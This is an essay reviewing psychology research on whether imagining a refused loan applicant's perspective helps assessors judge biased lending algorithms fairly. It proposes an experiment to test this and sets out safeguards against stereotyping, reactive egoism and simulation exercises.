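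Utz suggests that women may assume algorithms often discriminate against them. The description of the algorithm may also have given them a good reason to see this one as discriminatory. It listed gender, marital status and race among the information the algorithm used, even in the "unbiased" condition, which was unbiased only in its error rates. Someone who thinks a lender shouldn't consider an applicant's gender at all could reasonably call that algorithm discriminatory.

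That measure also confused people. Utz showed them how many people in each group had received a loan they couldn't repay. In the first experiment's biased version, this was 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, which was meant to show that the algorithm favoured men. Only 47% of participants who saw these figures concluded this, while 29% thought it favoured women. Those 29% may have been right, since a loan that someone can't repay may do them more harm than good. In the second experiment, with simpler figures and a clearer question, 77% gave the intended answer.

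Knowing about the bias barely affected whether participants thought an algorithm should make loan decisions, and in both full samples the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. An assessor who wants a clear verdict should therefore ask separately whether the model disadvantages a group and whether the lender should use it.

### When the algorithm disadvantages a friend

Race produced a stronger difference in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2024), an experiment with 442 White Americans and 162 people of colour. Each participant thought of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and got different results. In one, a banking website charged one of them a higher interest rate. Half the participants always did worse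 than the friend, and the other half always did better.

The figures below are averages across the nine scenarios, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | People of colour, friend does worse | People of colour, participant does worse | White, friend does worse | White, participant does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is fair | 3.31 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Trust in the system | 2.89 | 2.49 | 2.57 | 2.84 |
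| The outcome is questionable | 4.89 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 4.69 |
| Likely to happen in my life | 3.96 | 4.07 | 4.32 | 3.50 |

People of colour found the outcome less fair when the system disadvantaged them than when it disadvantaged their friend, as the outcome favourability effect predicts. White participants, by contrast, trusted the system more and questioned it less when it disadvantaged them. Their fairness ratings differed by only 0.05 between the two cases, which could easily be chance.

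Part of the explanation may be that White participants thought it less likely that a system would treat them worse than it treated a friend of colour. If they saw their own bad result as a fluke, they had less reason to suspect discrimination. The fairness question may also have made the results less clear, because it asked how fair the outcome was "for you". A participant who received the cheaper loan might have found the outcome fair for herself but unfair to her friend.

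Kim and colleagues' results give a White assessor another reason to prefer imagine-other to imagine-self, although their study didn't test perspective-taking instructions. If she imagines the model refusing her, she may attribute it to bad luck, but she seems more likely to ask why if she imagines it refusing a friend of colour with the same income and education.

### Telling people about past injustice

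A lender might try to prepare its assessors by telling them about the history of discrimination in lending. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with 716 Americans and a hiring algorithm. Half the participants first read two paragraphs about how American employers have long discriminated against Black applicants and still do. All participants then read that the algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications.

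The two paragraphs made no difference on average because they moved people in opposite directions. Participants rated how much they agreed that the algorithm's scores and results were fair, on a scale from −3 to 3. After reading about past injustice, the average fell from about −1.32 to −1.59 among White participants and rose from −1.56 to −1.17 among participants from racial minorities. Both groups still thought the algorithm unfair.

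To explain this surprising result, Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how badly humans have treated Black applicants may make an algorithm look more objective by comparison. Similarly, an earlier paper by Bigman, Yam and colleagues, *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, linked the threat of inequality to a greater preference for algorithms. Someone who expects a prejudiced manager could see even a biased algorithm as an improvement.

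Only 127 of the 344 participants outside the White group were Black, so most didn't belong to the group the algorithm disadvantaged. But the results were consistent when the researchers divided participants into narrower racial categories.

Some participants were also told that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions and could repeat human biases. This helped them understand how such algorithms work but had almost no effect on fairness ratings overall. So a lender can't assume a technical briefing will make its assessors more critical.

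The results also show that assessors may be comparing the lender's model with different things. One may compare it with a fair model, and another with the loan officers it replaced. Both can be right, because a model can be unfair and still be less unfair than those loan officers. The lender should tell its assessors which comparison to make, and should probably ask for both.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and for bail. People of all political leanings and identities disliked algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups, but they disagreed about "affirmative" algorithms, which favour historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated affirmative algorithms as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives rated them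 as badly as discriminatory ones. The disagreement came partly from different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised, and imagining a refused applicant's feelings seems unlikely to settle that question.

### A rigged credit scorer

The most direct test of perspective-taking with a biased algorithm is a small experiment in Germany. *The feeling of being classified* (Schlagowski, Volanti et al., 2024) tested whether virtual reality (VR) would make people more aware of an algorithm's bias than imagination alone. The researchers recruited 22 people aged 18 to 26, mostly students, on a university campus.

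Each participant played eight characters who were applying for credit. For four of them, the participant read a printed profile, imagined being that person and answered questions on an ordinary computer. For the other four, the participant wore a headset and motion trackers and saw the character's body move with their own, first in the mirror of a virtual lift and then in a virtual copy of the laboratory. Participants had the same time to get used to each character in both conditions, and the order of the conditions was random.

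After the participant entered a character's details, a simulated AI system appeared to calculate a credit score, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The profiles listed age, gender, income, savings, profession and origin, but only age and gender affected the scores.

| Character | Score when imagined | Score in VR |
|---|---|---|
| Older man | 97% | 98% |
| Older woman | 37% | 38% |
| Young man | 33% | 31% |
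| Young woman | 8% | 6% |

Participants felt more empathy for the characters after embodying them in VR than after imagining them, and they rated the system as less fair. On a scale from 1 (not fair) to 7 (fair), the average rating was 1.90 after VR and 2.95 after imagining.

This experiment can't show whether perspective-taking makes people more critical of a biased algorithm, because participants took the characters' perspectives in both conditions. A third condition, in which people simply read the eight profiles and scores, might have produced a rating of 2.95, 1.90, or something else. The experiment does suggest that the more immersive of the two ways of taking a perspective has a stronger effect.

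The stronger effect didn't come with a better understanding of the bias. The researchers asked participants what they thought the system's decisions depended on. Of the 42 reasons they gave after imagining the characters, 27 were correct (64%), compared with 35 of 57 after VR (61%). Participants also gave more wrong reasons after VR. For example, six answers mentioned income, which nobody mentioned after the imagination exercise.

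Fairness ratings for individual characters mostly followed the characters' scores. Participants thought the system was fairest when they were playing the older man, who got nearly full marks. They gave similar ratings for the older woman and the young man, whose scores were similar, even though the system had marked her down for her gender and him for his age. This looks like the outcome favourability effect, except that people were reacting to a character's result instead of their own. But the characters with low scores were also the ones the system had treated unfairly, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to the score from a reaction to the injustice.

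The young woman was an exception. When participants only imagined being her, they rated the system as fairer than one would expect from her score of 8%. Schlagowski and colleagues suggest that participants, being mostly young and female, saw her as someone like themselves and didn't expect a student on a low income to get credit. The second reason is plausible, but the first doesn't fit their figures, since 13 of the 22 participants were men.

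The statistics contain another apparent slip. The researchers report p-values of 0.001 for the difference in empathy and 0.004 for the difference in fairness, then say that the Holm-Bonferroni correction for running several tests raised these to 0.0167 and 0.025. Those two numbers are 0.05/3 and 0.05/2, the thresholds the method sets for the first and second of three tests, so they are probably thresholds misreported as p-values. Both original p-values are below these thresholds, so the differences remain significant, and the evidence is somewhat stronger than the printed figures imply.

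A harder problem is that the two conditions used different characters. Participants might have rated the system lower in VR partly because of which four characters they met there. The researchers accepted this risk because participants who met the same characters twice might have thought the system remembered them.

Even so, the lender could borrow from this setup. Most participants could work out what the system was doing because they played people who differed in age and gender and saw all their scores. An assessor who imagines a single refused applicant has nothing to compare the refusal with. If she imagines four applicants with similar finances but different ages and genders, and runs each through the model, she might discover the bias as well as feel its effects.

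### Prompting the customer's view with information

The information assessors receive can also lead them towards a customer's view. *Enhancing Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making Through Perspective Taking* (Afrashteh, Davern and Asadi Someh, 2020) proposes an experiment on this. It would vary the explanations and performance figures people see, then measure what they choose, how fair they think the decisions are and how confident they feel.

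One comparison was between factual and counterfactual explanations. For the loan model, a factual explanation might be "the model refused her because her debts are high". A counterfactual one describes what would have changed the decision, such as "the model would have approved her if she had owed $2,000 less". The counterfactual version is closer to the applicant's concerns because she wants to know what she could have done, while the lender mainly wants to know why she is risky.

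The other comparison concerned how to present the model's errors. A report that emphasises false negatives draws attention to the good borrowers the lender refused. In the loan example with five positions, it would reveal a gap between the groups that the lender's own measure doesn't show. That gap is relevant to an assessor's verdict, and she wouldn't discover it by imagining an applicant's disappointment.

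A one-sided figure could make any model look bad. Even a model with equal wrongful denial rates across groups refuses some good borrowers, and an assessor who sees only the wrongful denials might condemn it for errors that no lender could avoid.

Kuhl and Bush (2025) studied how people adopt an AI system's bias and found that explanations reversed the bias people had adopted. Someone who has learned to favour men and then switches to favouring women is still treating applicants unfairly, so an experiment on explanations needs to check for overcorrection.

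### The missing experiment

These studies don't answer the lender's main question, which is whether asking people to imagine the applicant's view helps them tell unfair algorithms from fair ones. An experiment could answer it by comparing people's judgments of both kinds of algorithm with and without that instruction.

Each participant would judge 20 lending models, ten unfair and ten fair. Each unfair model would have an obvious fault. For instance, it might mark applicants down for their parents' birthplace, which has nothing to do with repayment, and so refuse 25% of good borrowers in one group and 10% in the other. The fair models would use only relevant information and refuse 10% of good borrowers in both groups. Every model would come with the story of a good borrower it had refused, and the stories would be equally sad for fair and unfair models. Otherwise, participants could pick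 out the unfair models by sympathy alone.

The experimenters could add models whose refusal gap comes entirely from different base rates, but they should analyse those separately, because people disagree about whether such a gap is fair.

Five groups of participants would be enough:

1. The first group reads about the models and writes whatever it likes about each.
2. The second imagines how the refused borrower experiences the decision, and writes about that.
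3. The third does the same for a borrower whom the model approved.
4. The fourth judges loan officers who made the same decisions as the models, and writes freely.
5. The fifth judges the same loan officers after imagining the refused borrower's experience.

The experimenters should not tell the free-writing groups to be objective, since that instruction has effects of its own. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show what perspective-taking does. Group 3 would show whether people just follow the imagined outcome, because the models are the same and only the borrower's luck has changed. The two groups judging loan officers would show whether the perspective-taking instruction works as well when people judge humans as when they judge software. Participants should also rate intent and harm separately, so the experimenters can see which rating the instruction changes.

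The main results would be the share of unfair models that participants condemn, *H*, and the share of fair models that they condemn, *F*. Psychologists have a standard way to separate accuracy from suspicion using these two numbers:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A person with a higher *d′* is better at telling unfair models from fair ones, and a person with a lower *c* needs less evidence to call a model unfair.

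In the earlier example, an assessor condemned five unfair models and two fair ones before the instruction, then eight and five after it. Her *d′* was 0.84 both before (0 + 0.84) and after (0.84 − 0), so her accuracy didn't change. Her *c* fell from 0.42 to −0.42, which means she only became more suspicious. If she had instead condemned eight unfair models and still two fair ones after the instruction, *d′* would have doubled to 1.68, and the lender would have a good reason to use the instruction.

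The sample should include enough people of different races and genders for the experimenters to report results for each group separately. In the experiment on past injustice, an average close to zero hid two real effects, and the same could happen here.

It would also have to be much larger than 22 people. If the instruction's effect is no bigger than the average effect on attitudes towards other groups, detecting it takes about 435 people per group. If its effects on judgments of software and of loan officers differ by that same amount, detecting the difference takes about 870 per group, or 4,350 in all. Fewer might be enough, since each person judges 20 cases. At the rate Lima and colleagues paid, about $16 an hour, half an hour of everyone's time would cost roughly $35,000, before the recruitment website's fees.

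## How perspective-taking can make the judgment worse

Until someone runs that experiment, a lender can at least guard against the ways perspective-taking has already backfired. An assessor who imagines a refused applicant's month has a few pages of records to go on, and she has to make up the rest. She may draw on stereotypes or on her own life. She may also have a stake in the answer, or worry about what the applicant thinks of her. (She may simply guess wrong, too, or favour the one person she imagined over everyone else, but those are separate problems.)

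### Filling in the file with stereotypes

The old man in Galinsky and Moskowitz's photograph did not clearly fit the stereotype of old people. In *Perspective taking can increase stereotyping* (2013), Skorinko and Sinclair tested what happens when the person does seem to fit it. They report that, compared with not taking the person's perspective, taking the perspective of an ambiguous old person reduced stereotyping, as in the earlier experiments, but taking the perspective of someone who clearly matched the stereotype increased it. They then extended the result to overweight people.

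Their explanation is that perspective-takers build the other person's view out of whatever is most prominent, and an obvious stereotype is very prominent. Negative information unrelated to the stereotype didn't have the same effect. Skorinko's dissertation, *Perspective Taking and Stereotyping* (2007), also describes an experiment in which a third of the participants first worked with words that brought stereotypes of old people to mind, while the others worked with words about themselves or with negative words. Everyone then saw the same ambiguous old man. Perspective-takers with the stereotype in mind stereotyped him more, and this difference must have come from what people were already thinking about.

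This should worry a lender because its model turns down applicants whose records resemble those of past defaulters, so the refused applicants will mostly look like bad borrowers, even those who would have repaid. Suppose a woman from group B has changed jobs three times in two years and missed two payments. She may be a nurse on short contracts who would repay in full. But if the assessor already thinks people in group B are careless with money, spending five minutes imagining her week could strengthen that belief.

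The assessor's essay should show whether this has happened. A sentence like "she has never been good with money" is a warning sign if nothing in the file supports it. The lender could also give several assessors the same file, with the applicant's group changed in half the copies. If the assessors tend to describe the borrower as having bad luck when she is from group A and bad habits when she is from group B, they didn't get that difference from the file.

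The most promising remedy is to add more information about the person to the file. After the memory experiment about Robert, Todd and colleagues found that perspective-takers were also more likely to explain behaviour that contradicted a stereotype by the person's character, instead of dismissing it as a fluke. They can only do this if the file contains evidence against the stereotype, so a lender could add the nurse's employment contracts and her record of paying off an earlier loan. Nobody seems to have tested whether this prevents the effect that Skorinko and Sinclair found.

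Stereotypes can also influence how perspective-takers behave. In nine studies, people who imagined someone else's perspective rated that person's stereotypical traits, good and bad, as more true of themselves. Those who took a professor's perspective did better on an analytic task, and those who took a cheerleader's did worse. An assessor who spent the morning imagining applicants she considers bad at maths might then do worse at analysing error rates that afternoon. This is a minor worry, though, because psychologists have had trouble repeating similar results, in which just thinking about professors improved people's quiz scores.

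Defenders of perspective-taking can cite *Perception through a perspective-taking lens* (Ku, Wang and Galinsky, 2010), which reports three studies in which perspective-takers used stereotypes more in their own behaviour but less in their judgments of others. This is mostly reassuring for the lender, because an assessor's job is to judge. But it doesn't fully answer Skorinko and Sinclair, who found more stereotyping in people's judgments when the person being judged seemed to fit the stereotype.

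The finding comes from four experiments by one pair of researchers. The dissertation probably describes some of the same experiments, so it shouldn't count as a replication. The result is plausible and easy to guard against, but a lender shouldn't assume that every stereotypical file will have this effect.

### Filling in the file with oneself

Galinsky and Moskowitz argued that perspective-taking works by extending one's own traits to a group. If so, it should help less when people think badly of themselves. In two early experiments, perspective-takers with high self-esteem rated another group more positively than those with low self-esteem did. Self-esteem made no such difference among people who hadn't taken anyone's perspective.

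Todd and Burgmer (2013), in *Perspective taking and automatic intergroup evaluation change*, tested the idea with a sorting task that measures how quickly people pair groups with good and bad words. Fifty-eight German students first did a version that measured how positively they saw themselves. They then wrote about a photograph of a Turkish man, either taking his perspective or staying objective, and did another version that measured their preference for Germans over Turks. Perspective-taking clearly weakened that preference among students whose self-view was one standard deviation more positive than average (standardised coefficient −0.64), but made no detectable difference among those one standard deviation below average (0.09).

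In their next experiment, Todd and Burgmer changed students' views of themselves instead of just measuring them. A computer flashed the word "I" for 13 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, followed by either a negative word such as "lazy" or a neutral one such as "chair". After 30 of these trials, the students wrote about an old man. Some took his perspective and the rest got no special instruction. Perspective-taking reduced the preference for young people over old people by 0.79 standard deviations among students who had seen neutral words, but didn't reduce it among those who had seen negative words.

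That experiment had 81 students in four conditions, about 20 in each, and the difference between the two results was barely significant (p = 0.04). So four small experiments, by researchers who have often worked together, point the same way. They show perspective-taking failing to help, which is less serious than making the judgment worse.

The experiments measured warmth rather than fairness, so they give the lender no good reason to choose assessors by their self-esteem. But an assessor's feelings about herself can affect her view of the applicant. If she is still ashamed of an old credit card debt, she might be harsh or unusually forgiving with a borrower who has one too.

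An assessor can check whether she has imagined herself instead of the applicant by marking every detail in her essay that came from her own life. If she wrote that the applicant "could always ask her parents", and the file doesn't mention any parents, she probably has. Asking her to imagine the applicant's perspective, rather than herself in the applicant's place, should reduce the problem. Using several assessors also helps, because a bad week is unlikely to affect all of them.

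### Judging complaints about one's own system

Complaints about a model often go first to the company that built it or the lender that runs it. Unlike the assessor discussed so far, both have something to gain from the verdict, and perspective-taking can make people more selfish when their interests conflict.

Epley describes an experiment based on the overfishing of cod in the North Atlantic. Four people each represented a different fishing group. They learned how much fish the stock needed to survive, how much each group could catch, and what else each group could fish if the cod ran out. After discussing a fair solution for 25 minutes, each person privately reported how much their group would catch the following year. In the perspective-taking condition, they first considered what each of the other groups would consider fair. The stock collapsed fastest in this condition.

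Considering other people can lead us to act more selfishly, which Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) call "reactive egoism" in *When perspective taking increases taking*. In their experiments, people who considered the other members of their group said it was fair to take less for themselves, but then took more. Thinking about competitors seems to remind people how selfishly competitors behave, so they take more to protect themselves. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating.

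Suppose the vendor that sold the lender its model has to compensate an applicant whom the model wrongly refused. The vendor's complaints team plans to offer $600, which it thinks is fair. After imagining the applicant's view, the team decides $800 would be fairer. But it also imagines her exaggerating her losses and haggling, so it offers $400 to leave room for negotiation. The applicant is $200 worse off, even though the team's opinion of what is fair has improved.

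The figures are invented and a fishery differs from a complaint, but the example shows what a manager should look for. She should compare what the team calls fair with what it does. She should also look for assumed motives that aren't in the complaint, such as "she's after a payout".

Perspective-taking may also worsen the judgment of people who are loyal to the company. In *How perspective-taking helps and hinders group-based guilt* (2009), researchers confronted 153 native Dutch participants with their group's past mistreatment of other groups. Taking the other side's perspective increased guilt among people who identified weakly with their own group but reduced it among those who identified strongly. *Social Identification Structures the Effects of Perspective Taking* reports two more experiments in which perspective-taking made strong identifiers see another group less favorably. If loyalty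 to a company has the same effect as identifying with a nationality, the most loyal engineers would be a poor choice to take the perspective of the people their model harms.

Perspective-taking may also make people who have put in a lot of work resentful. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) ran four experiments on how people share credit in groups. Members who had contributed a lot became less satisfied when they considered the others' contributions. A vendor that spent months testing its model might think about what the lender did, conclude that the lender did very little, and become less willing to share responsibility for the errors.

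The evidence for reactive egoism is reasonably strong within these experiments, but most of it comes from the same three researchers. The findings about people who identify strongly with a group are less direct, because nobody in those studies was defending a product.

The finding about cooperation suggests that the vendor could reward its complaints team for finding faults instead of closing complaints, so that the team gains something when an applicant is right. This may help, but it is safer to give the decision to someone with no stake in it. The vendor's engineers can still imagine the applicant's situation to suggest harms worth investigating, but they shouldn't decide whether the complaint succeeds or how much it is worth.

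### Worrying about the applicant's opinion

An assessor who meets applicants will probably wonder what they think of her, which she doesn't have to do if she only reads their files. A well-paid White assessor who interviews a refused Black applicant might try to see the conversation from his side and end up imagining that he thinks she is prejudiced. Psychologists call a belief about how another group sees one's own a metastereotype.

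In Vorauer and Sasaki's *Helpful Only in the Abstract?* (2009), volunteers watched part of a documentary about the hardships of people in a minority group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *I Totally Empathize With You…Sometimes*. Some watched with an objective mindset and others with an empathetic one. When participants were dealing with a member of the other group, empathy didn't improve their attitudes as it usually does, and more prejudiced participants became more negative about that person. Empathy also cancelled the benefit that contact between groups normally brings. The researchers attributed these effects to negative metastereotypes, which are people's beliefs about how another group negatively stereotypes their own.

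In four other studies, perspective-taking made less prejudiced people treat a member of another group *less* positively, apparently because they became complacent and stopped making an effort. More prejudiced people tended to behave better, though not consistently. This doesn't fit well with Vorauer and Sasaki's result, in which the more prejudiced people reacted badly. The results may differ because people can dislike someone and still be polite to them, but confirming that would take more research. For now, there is better evidence that perspective-taking can disrupt a meeting than there is about whose behaviour it disrupts.

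There is also evidence on the other side. *Perspective-Taking Increases Willingness to Engage in Intergroup Contact* (Wang, Tai and colleagues, 2014) reports three studies in which perspective-taking made people more willing to have contact with members of groups with a bad reputation. In one of them, perspective-takers sat closer to a hooligan than the control group did, while people who had tried to suppress their stereotypes sat further away. But willingness to sit near someone doesn't ensure a good conversation. Perspective-taking might make an assessor more willing to meet people from such a group and then make her conversations with them worse.

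If the assessor's interview notes mostly record how she came across, or how she reassured the applicant that the lender takes discrimination seriously, she was probably paying too much attention to herself. A complacent interviewer might be harder to spot, but very short notes and few follow-up questions would be a clue.

The simplest remedy is for the assessor to do the imagining alone before the interview and turn it into a list of questions, then concentrate during the interview on asking them and writing down the answers. This follows from Vorauer and Sasaki's conclusion that empathy helps outside a meeting but not within one. However, expecting a meeting might be enough to start the worrying, in which case someone else should conduct the interview.

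### Pretending to be disadvantaged

Some organisations have staff briefly act out a disadvantage rather than just imagine it. A lender, for example, might ask its managers to go a week without bank cards. The best evidence on such exercises comes from disability simulations, in which people without a particular disability put on a blindfold or use a wheelchair.

In *Crip For A Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) randomly assigned 60 undergraduates to simulations of dyslexia, hearing loss or a mobility impairment. In a second experiment, 50 undergraduates each simulated dyslexia, hearing loss and low vision. After both experiments, the students felt warmer towards disabled people, but also more confused, embarrassed and helpless. Their attitudes about interacting with disabled people didn't improve. In the second experiment they expressed more pity and more discomfort about such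 interactions, and they were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility. The students nonetheless reported a better "understanding of what the disability experience is like".

Both experiments compared the same students before and after the simulation. Neither had a control group, so it is hard to be sure that the simulation caused every change, though it very likely caused the embarrassment.

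A simulation mostly shows people what it is like to be a beginner. Somebody who steers a wheelchair around a buffet for the first time learns how hard it is, but not how people manage after ten years or what still gets in their way. Similarly, a manager who goes without bank cards for a week, knowing she will get them back, may find it stressful and humiliating. She won't learn which shops give credit, which bills can wait, or what another refusal means to someone who has already had six.

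Other research is more favorable to simulations. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) combined 12 studies, though each outcome had results from only a few of them.

| Outcome | Change, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anxiety, straight afterwards | 1.51 higher | 0.05 to 2.98 | 2 |
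| Ideas about social inclusion, straight afterwards | 0.24 better | 0.01 to 0.47 | 5 |
| Stereotypes, at follow-up | 0.57 lower | 0.10 to 1.03 | 3 |

Results for stereotypes measured immediately afterwards and for willingness to act were inconclusive. Ma and Mak also give a reason not to treat the distress as purely a side effect. People with mobility disabilities report anger, frustration and helplessness when they can't get into a building, so a participant who feels the same may have learned something true about the building. This is a fair point only if she blames the stairs for her distress. She may instead blame the wheelchair and conclude that disabled people lead tragic lives.

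Simulations often cause distress, while the evidence on how they affect attitudes is mixed and limited. There is also little evidence yet that the obvious improvements help. Ma and Mak found no significant difference in stereotypes based on how long a programme lasted, whether disabled people helped to run it, or whether participants discussed it afterwards. However, they had so few studies that they could easily have missed a real difference.

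### Claiming to know someone else's experience

Designers who use simulations to try to feel what disabled people feel can also end up relying on their own impressions and ignoring the people they wanted to understand. Bennett (2020), a blind researcher, makes this argument in *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design*, developing it from earlier work with Daniela Rosner.

One of Bennett's examples is a voting machine that Los Angeles County hired the design firm IDEO to help develop in 2015. The designers consulted disabled people, but the team's leader also put on a blindfold and tried to buy a train ticket and use a cash machine. Noel Runyan, a blind member of the project's accessibility committee, wrote that he and others had to press repeatedly for a ballot box attached to each machine, so that people could vote without using their hands. Poll workers' representatives objected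 strongly, and the designers eventually settled on a translucent box, which let voters see that their ballot had gone in without revealing how they had voted.

A blindfolded designer at a ticket machine would not have discovered this, because he could still use his hands. Besides a good idea, the attached box needed somebody to keep arguing for it when other people pushed back.

Bennett also describes how credit can go to the wrong person. The kitchenware company OXO has long said that its founder, Sam Farber, designed a comfortable vegetable peeler for his wife, Betsey, who had arthritis. Betsey Farber, a retired architect, says the idea was hers. She told an interviewer that she expected people to remember her for "having arthritis rather than having the conceptual idea".

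Bennett chose these case studies to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often empathy exercises push people aside. The voting machine also ended up with many useful features, including adjustable text and audio output, and IDEO could reasonably say that its process worked. But the cases do show that designers can feel great sympathy for someone and still leave her out of the decisions, which attitude surveys would miss.

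The lender should watch for managers who use the exercise as evidence. If a refused applicant says the appeals process is impossible, and a manager replies that she lived without bank cards for a week and coped fine, the exercise has made her a worse judge. The lender should have a firm rule that a simulated experience cannot outweigh an applicant's account of a real one.

A better exercise would simulate the lender's system instead of the applicant's poverty. Nario-Redmond and colleagues recommend drawing attention to inaccessible buildings and discriminatory policies, not just to impairments. A manager could take a file containing a deliberate mistake and try to get it corrected through the lender's public phone line, without telling anyone who she is. She might really spend two hours on hold, but on a quiet afternoon with a salary coming in, so she would probably underestimate how bad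 it is for applicants. Still, she would come back with a list of things to fix.

Assessors could also start from what people say about their own lives. In *Building "Design Empathy" among HCI Students for People with Disabilities*, Motahar, Brown and colleagues (2023) propose teaching design students with a curated set of public social media posts by disabled people. Assessors could read borrowers' posts about refusals and debt in the same way. But whoever picks the posts greatly influences what the assessors learn, and people don't post about everything, especially money.

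## Checking the imagined view with affected people and with language models

Reading borrowers' posts gives an assessor a better basis for imagining a particular applicant's view, but she still can't tell whether she has understood him. To find out, she has to write down what she thinks he would say and then ask him. Most people would expect her to guess fairly well. When Eyal and colleagues described some of their experiments to 336 people online, 68% predicted that participants who put themselves in the other person's shoes would be more accurate than those given no such instruction.

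### Why trying harder didn't help

The prediction was wrong. Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). In the first 15 experiments, participants did tasks such as reading emotions from faces or spotting fake smiles and lies. In the other 10, they predicted what a stranger or romantic partner thought of things such as films, jokes and works of art.

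Participants followed the instruction: they reported trying harder to adopt the other person's view, and on some tasks they relied less on their own. But what they relied on instead was no more accurate, and accuracy sometimes fell. Eyal and colleagues wondered whether perspective-takers were thinking too hard and missing obvious answers, but simply telling people to think hard didn't significantly lower their scores. The researchers have no good explanation for the drop.

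The comparison group in these experiments also tried to predict what someone else thought or felt, so the experiments compared deliberate perspective-taking with ordinary guessing, not with ignoring the other person. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective-taking could remind people of things they already know but would otherwise overlook. Imagining an applicant might therefore help an assessor who would have looked only at the lender's repayment figures, even if it doesn't improve her guesses about what the applicant thinks.

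### Asking a partner about 20 opinions

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared perspective-taking with perspective-getting. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements.

The researchers randomly assigned each predictor a strategy. Some could use whatever approach they thought best. Others spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, as if they were that person. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about either all 20 statements or only the odd- or even-numbered ones.

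| | Own strategy | Perspective-taking | Asked about half (even, odd) | Asked about all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact predictions, out of 20 | 4.90 | 3.95 | 7.43, 6.35 | 8.60 |
| Exact predictions they believed they had made | 12.60 | 13.48 | 14.45, 13.53 | 14.80 |
| Average error, in scale points | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.15, 1.21 | 0.88 |

Random guessing would get about 2.9 of the 20 exactly right, and perspective-takers got only about one more. They got fewer exactly right than people using their own strategy, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.20). Their larger average error is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03). People who asked about everything still got fewer than half exactly right, partly because they heard their partner's opinions in words and had to convert them into numbers.

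Everyone greatly overestimated how well they did. People who asked about every statement got more than twice as many right as perspective-takers, but believed they had got only about one more right. So an assessor can't rely on her confidence that she understands an applicant.

Asking about half the statements improved people's predictions for that half, but for the other half they did no better than people who hadn't asked anything. Eyal and colleagues had expected this because the questionnaire's designers chose statements whose answers were unrelated to each other.

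### What carries over to loan applicants

Imagining someone's perspective doesn't supply facts the assessor lacks, which is the most useful lesson for the lender. If people can't work out their partner's opinions after ten years together, an assessor is unlikely to work out a stranger's from a loan file. Perspective-taking also reduced accuracy somewhat more with strangers than with partners, though that difference was unreliable.

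The finding that asking helps only on the items discussed may not carry over as well to applicants, because their complaints are probably related. Someone who minds getting no explanation probably also minds being unable to correct his records, so the assessor could learn something about one by asking about the other. But an applicant has more reason than a spouse to hide his opinion, particularly if he hopes to apply again.

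The biggest difference is that the couples' task had correct answers, whereas refused applicants will give many different answers. The assessor can learn what applicants experienced and what they object to by asking them, but how much authority their objections should have is a separate question.

Asking can also change the person who asks. Couples who had discussed every statement held somewhat more similar opinions to each other than couples who had discussed none. An assessor who spends a week interviewing angry applicants might start to share their opinion of the lender. Some of that change would be learning and some might just be agreeableness, which is another reason to write down a provisional verdict before the interviews.

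### Comparing the guess with the answers

The lender can turn this into a routine:

1. Before contacting anyone, the assessor writes the complaint she expects from a specific kind of applicant. She breaks it into separate items and predicts, from 1 to 7, how much each will matter.
2. An interviewer asks applicants open questions, such as "What happened after you got the letter?"
3. Only then does the interviewer go through the assessor's items and ask applicants to rate them.
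4. The assessor compares her predictions with the ratings, item by item, and lists everything that applicants raised and she didn't.

The order matters because a question can suggest an answer. If the interviewer starts with "Did you feel humiliated?", some applicants will agree out of politeness, and the assessor will wrongly conclude that she guessed well. It would be even better if the interviewer didn't see the assessor's predictions until after the open questions.

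Suppose the lender interviews 12 refused applicants from group B, with these invented results:

| Item | Assessor's prediction | Applicants' average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going without the money | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Getting no explanation | 4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Feeling humiliated | 6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Trying to correct a wrong record | Not on her list | Raised by 8 of 12 | Missed |

The assessor's average error on the first three items is 2.2 points. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, so a colleague should predict the same ratings without doing the perspective-taking exercise. If the colleague's average error is 1.6 points, the exercise didn't improve the assessor's accuracy on this occasion.

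The missed item is more useful than the score. Eight people spent time trying to correct a wrong record, and the lender can now check how many of its refusals relied on one. The lender should also list what its assessors miss in each audit. If they repeatedly expect humiliation and overlook paperwork, the next panel can take that into account from the start.

### Disagreement within a group

Research on judgments of racism suggests that the lender would get a poor picture of each racial group's views by inviting one member and treating that person's answer as the group's. In *Analytic Racecraft* (Martinez, 2024), 1,211 people in three studies rated how racist they found various anti-immigrant tweets. Average ratings differed between racial categories, but people within each category disagreed much more than they agreed.

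*Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first study recruited roughly equal numbers of Black, Latino and White Americans. The tweets concerned Donald Trump's border wall and his ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, and ranged from calls for violence to coded remarks about security. Participants rated every tweet three times on a scale from 1 to 9 so that Martinez could separate real disagreement from careless answering.

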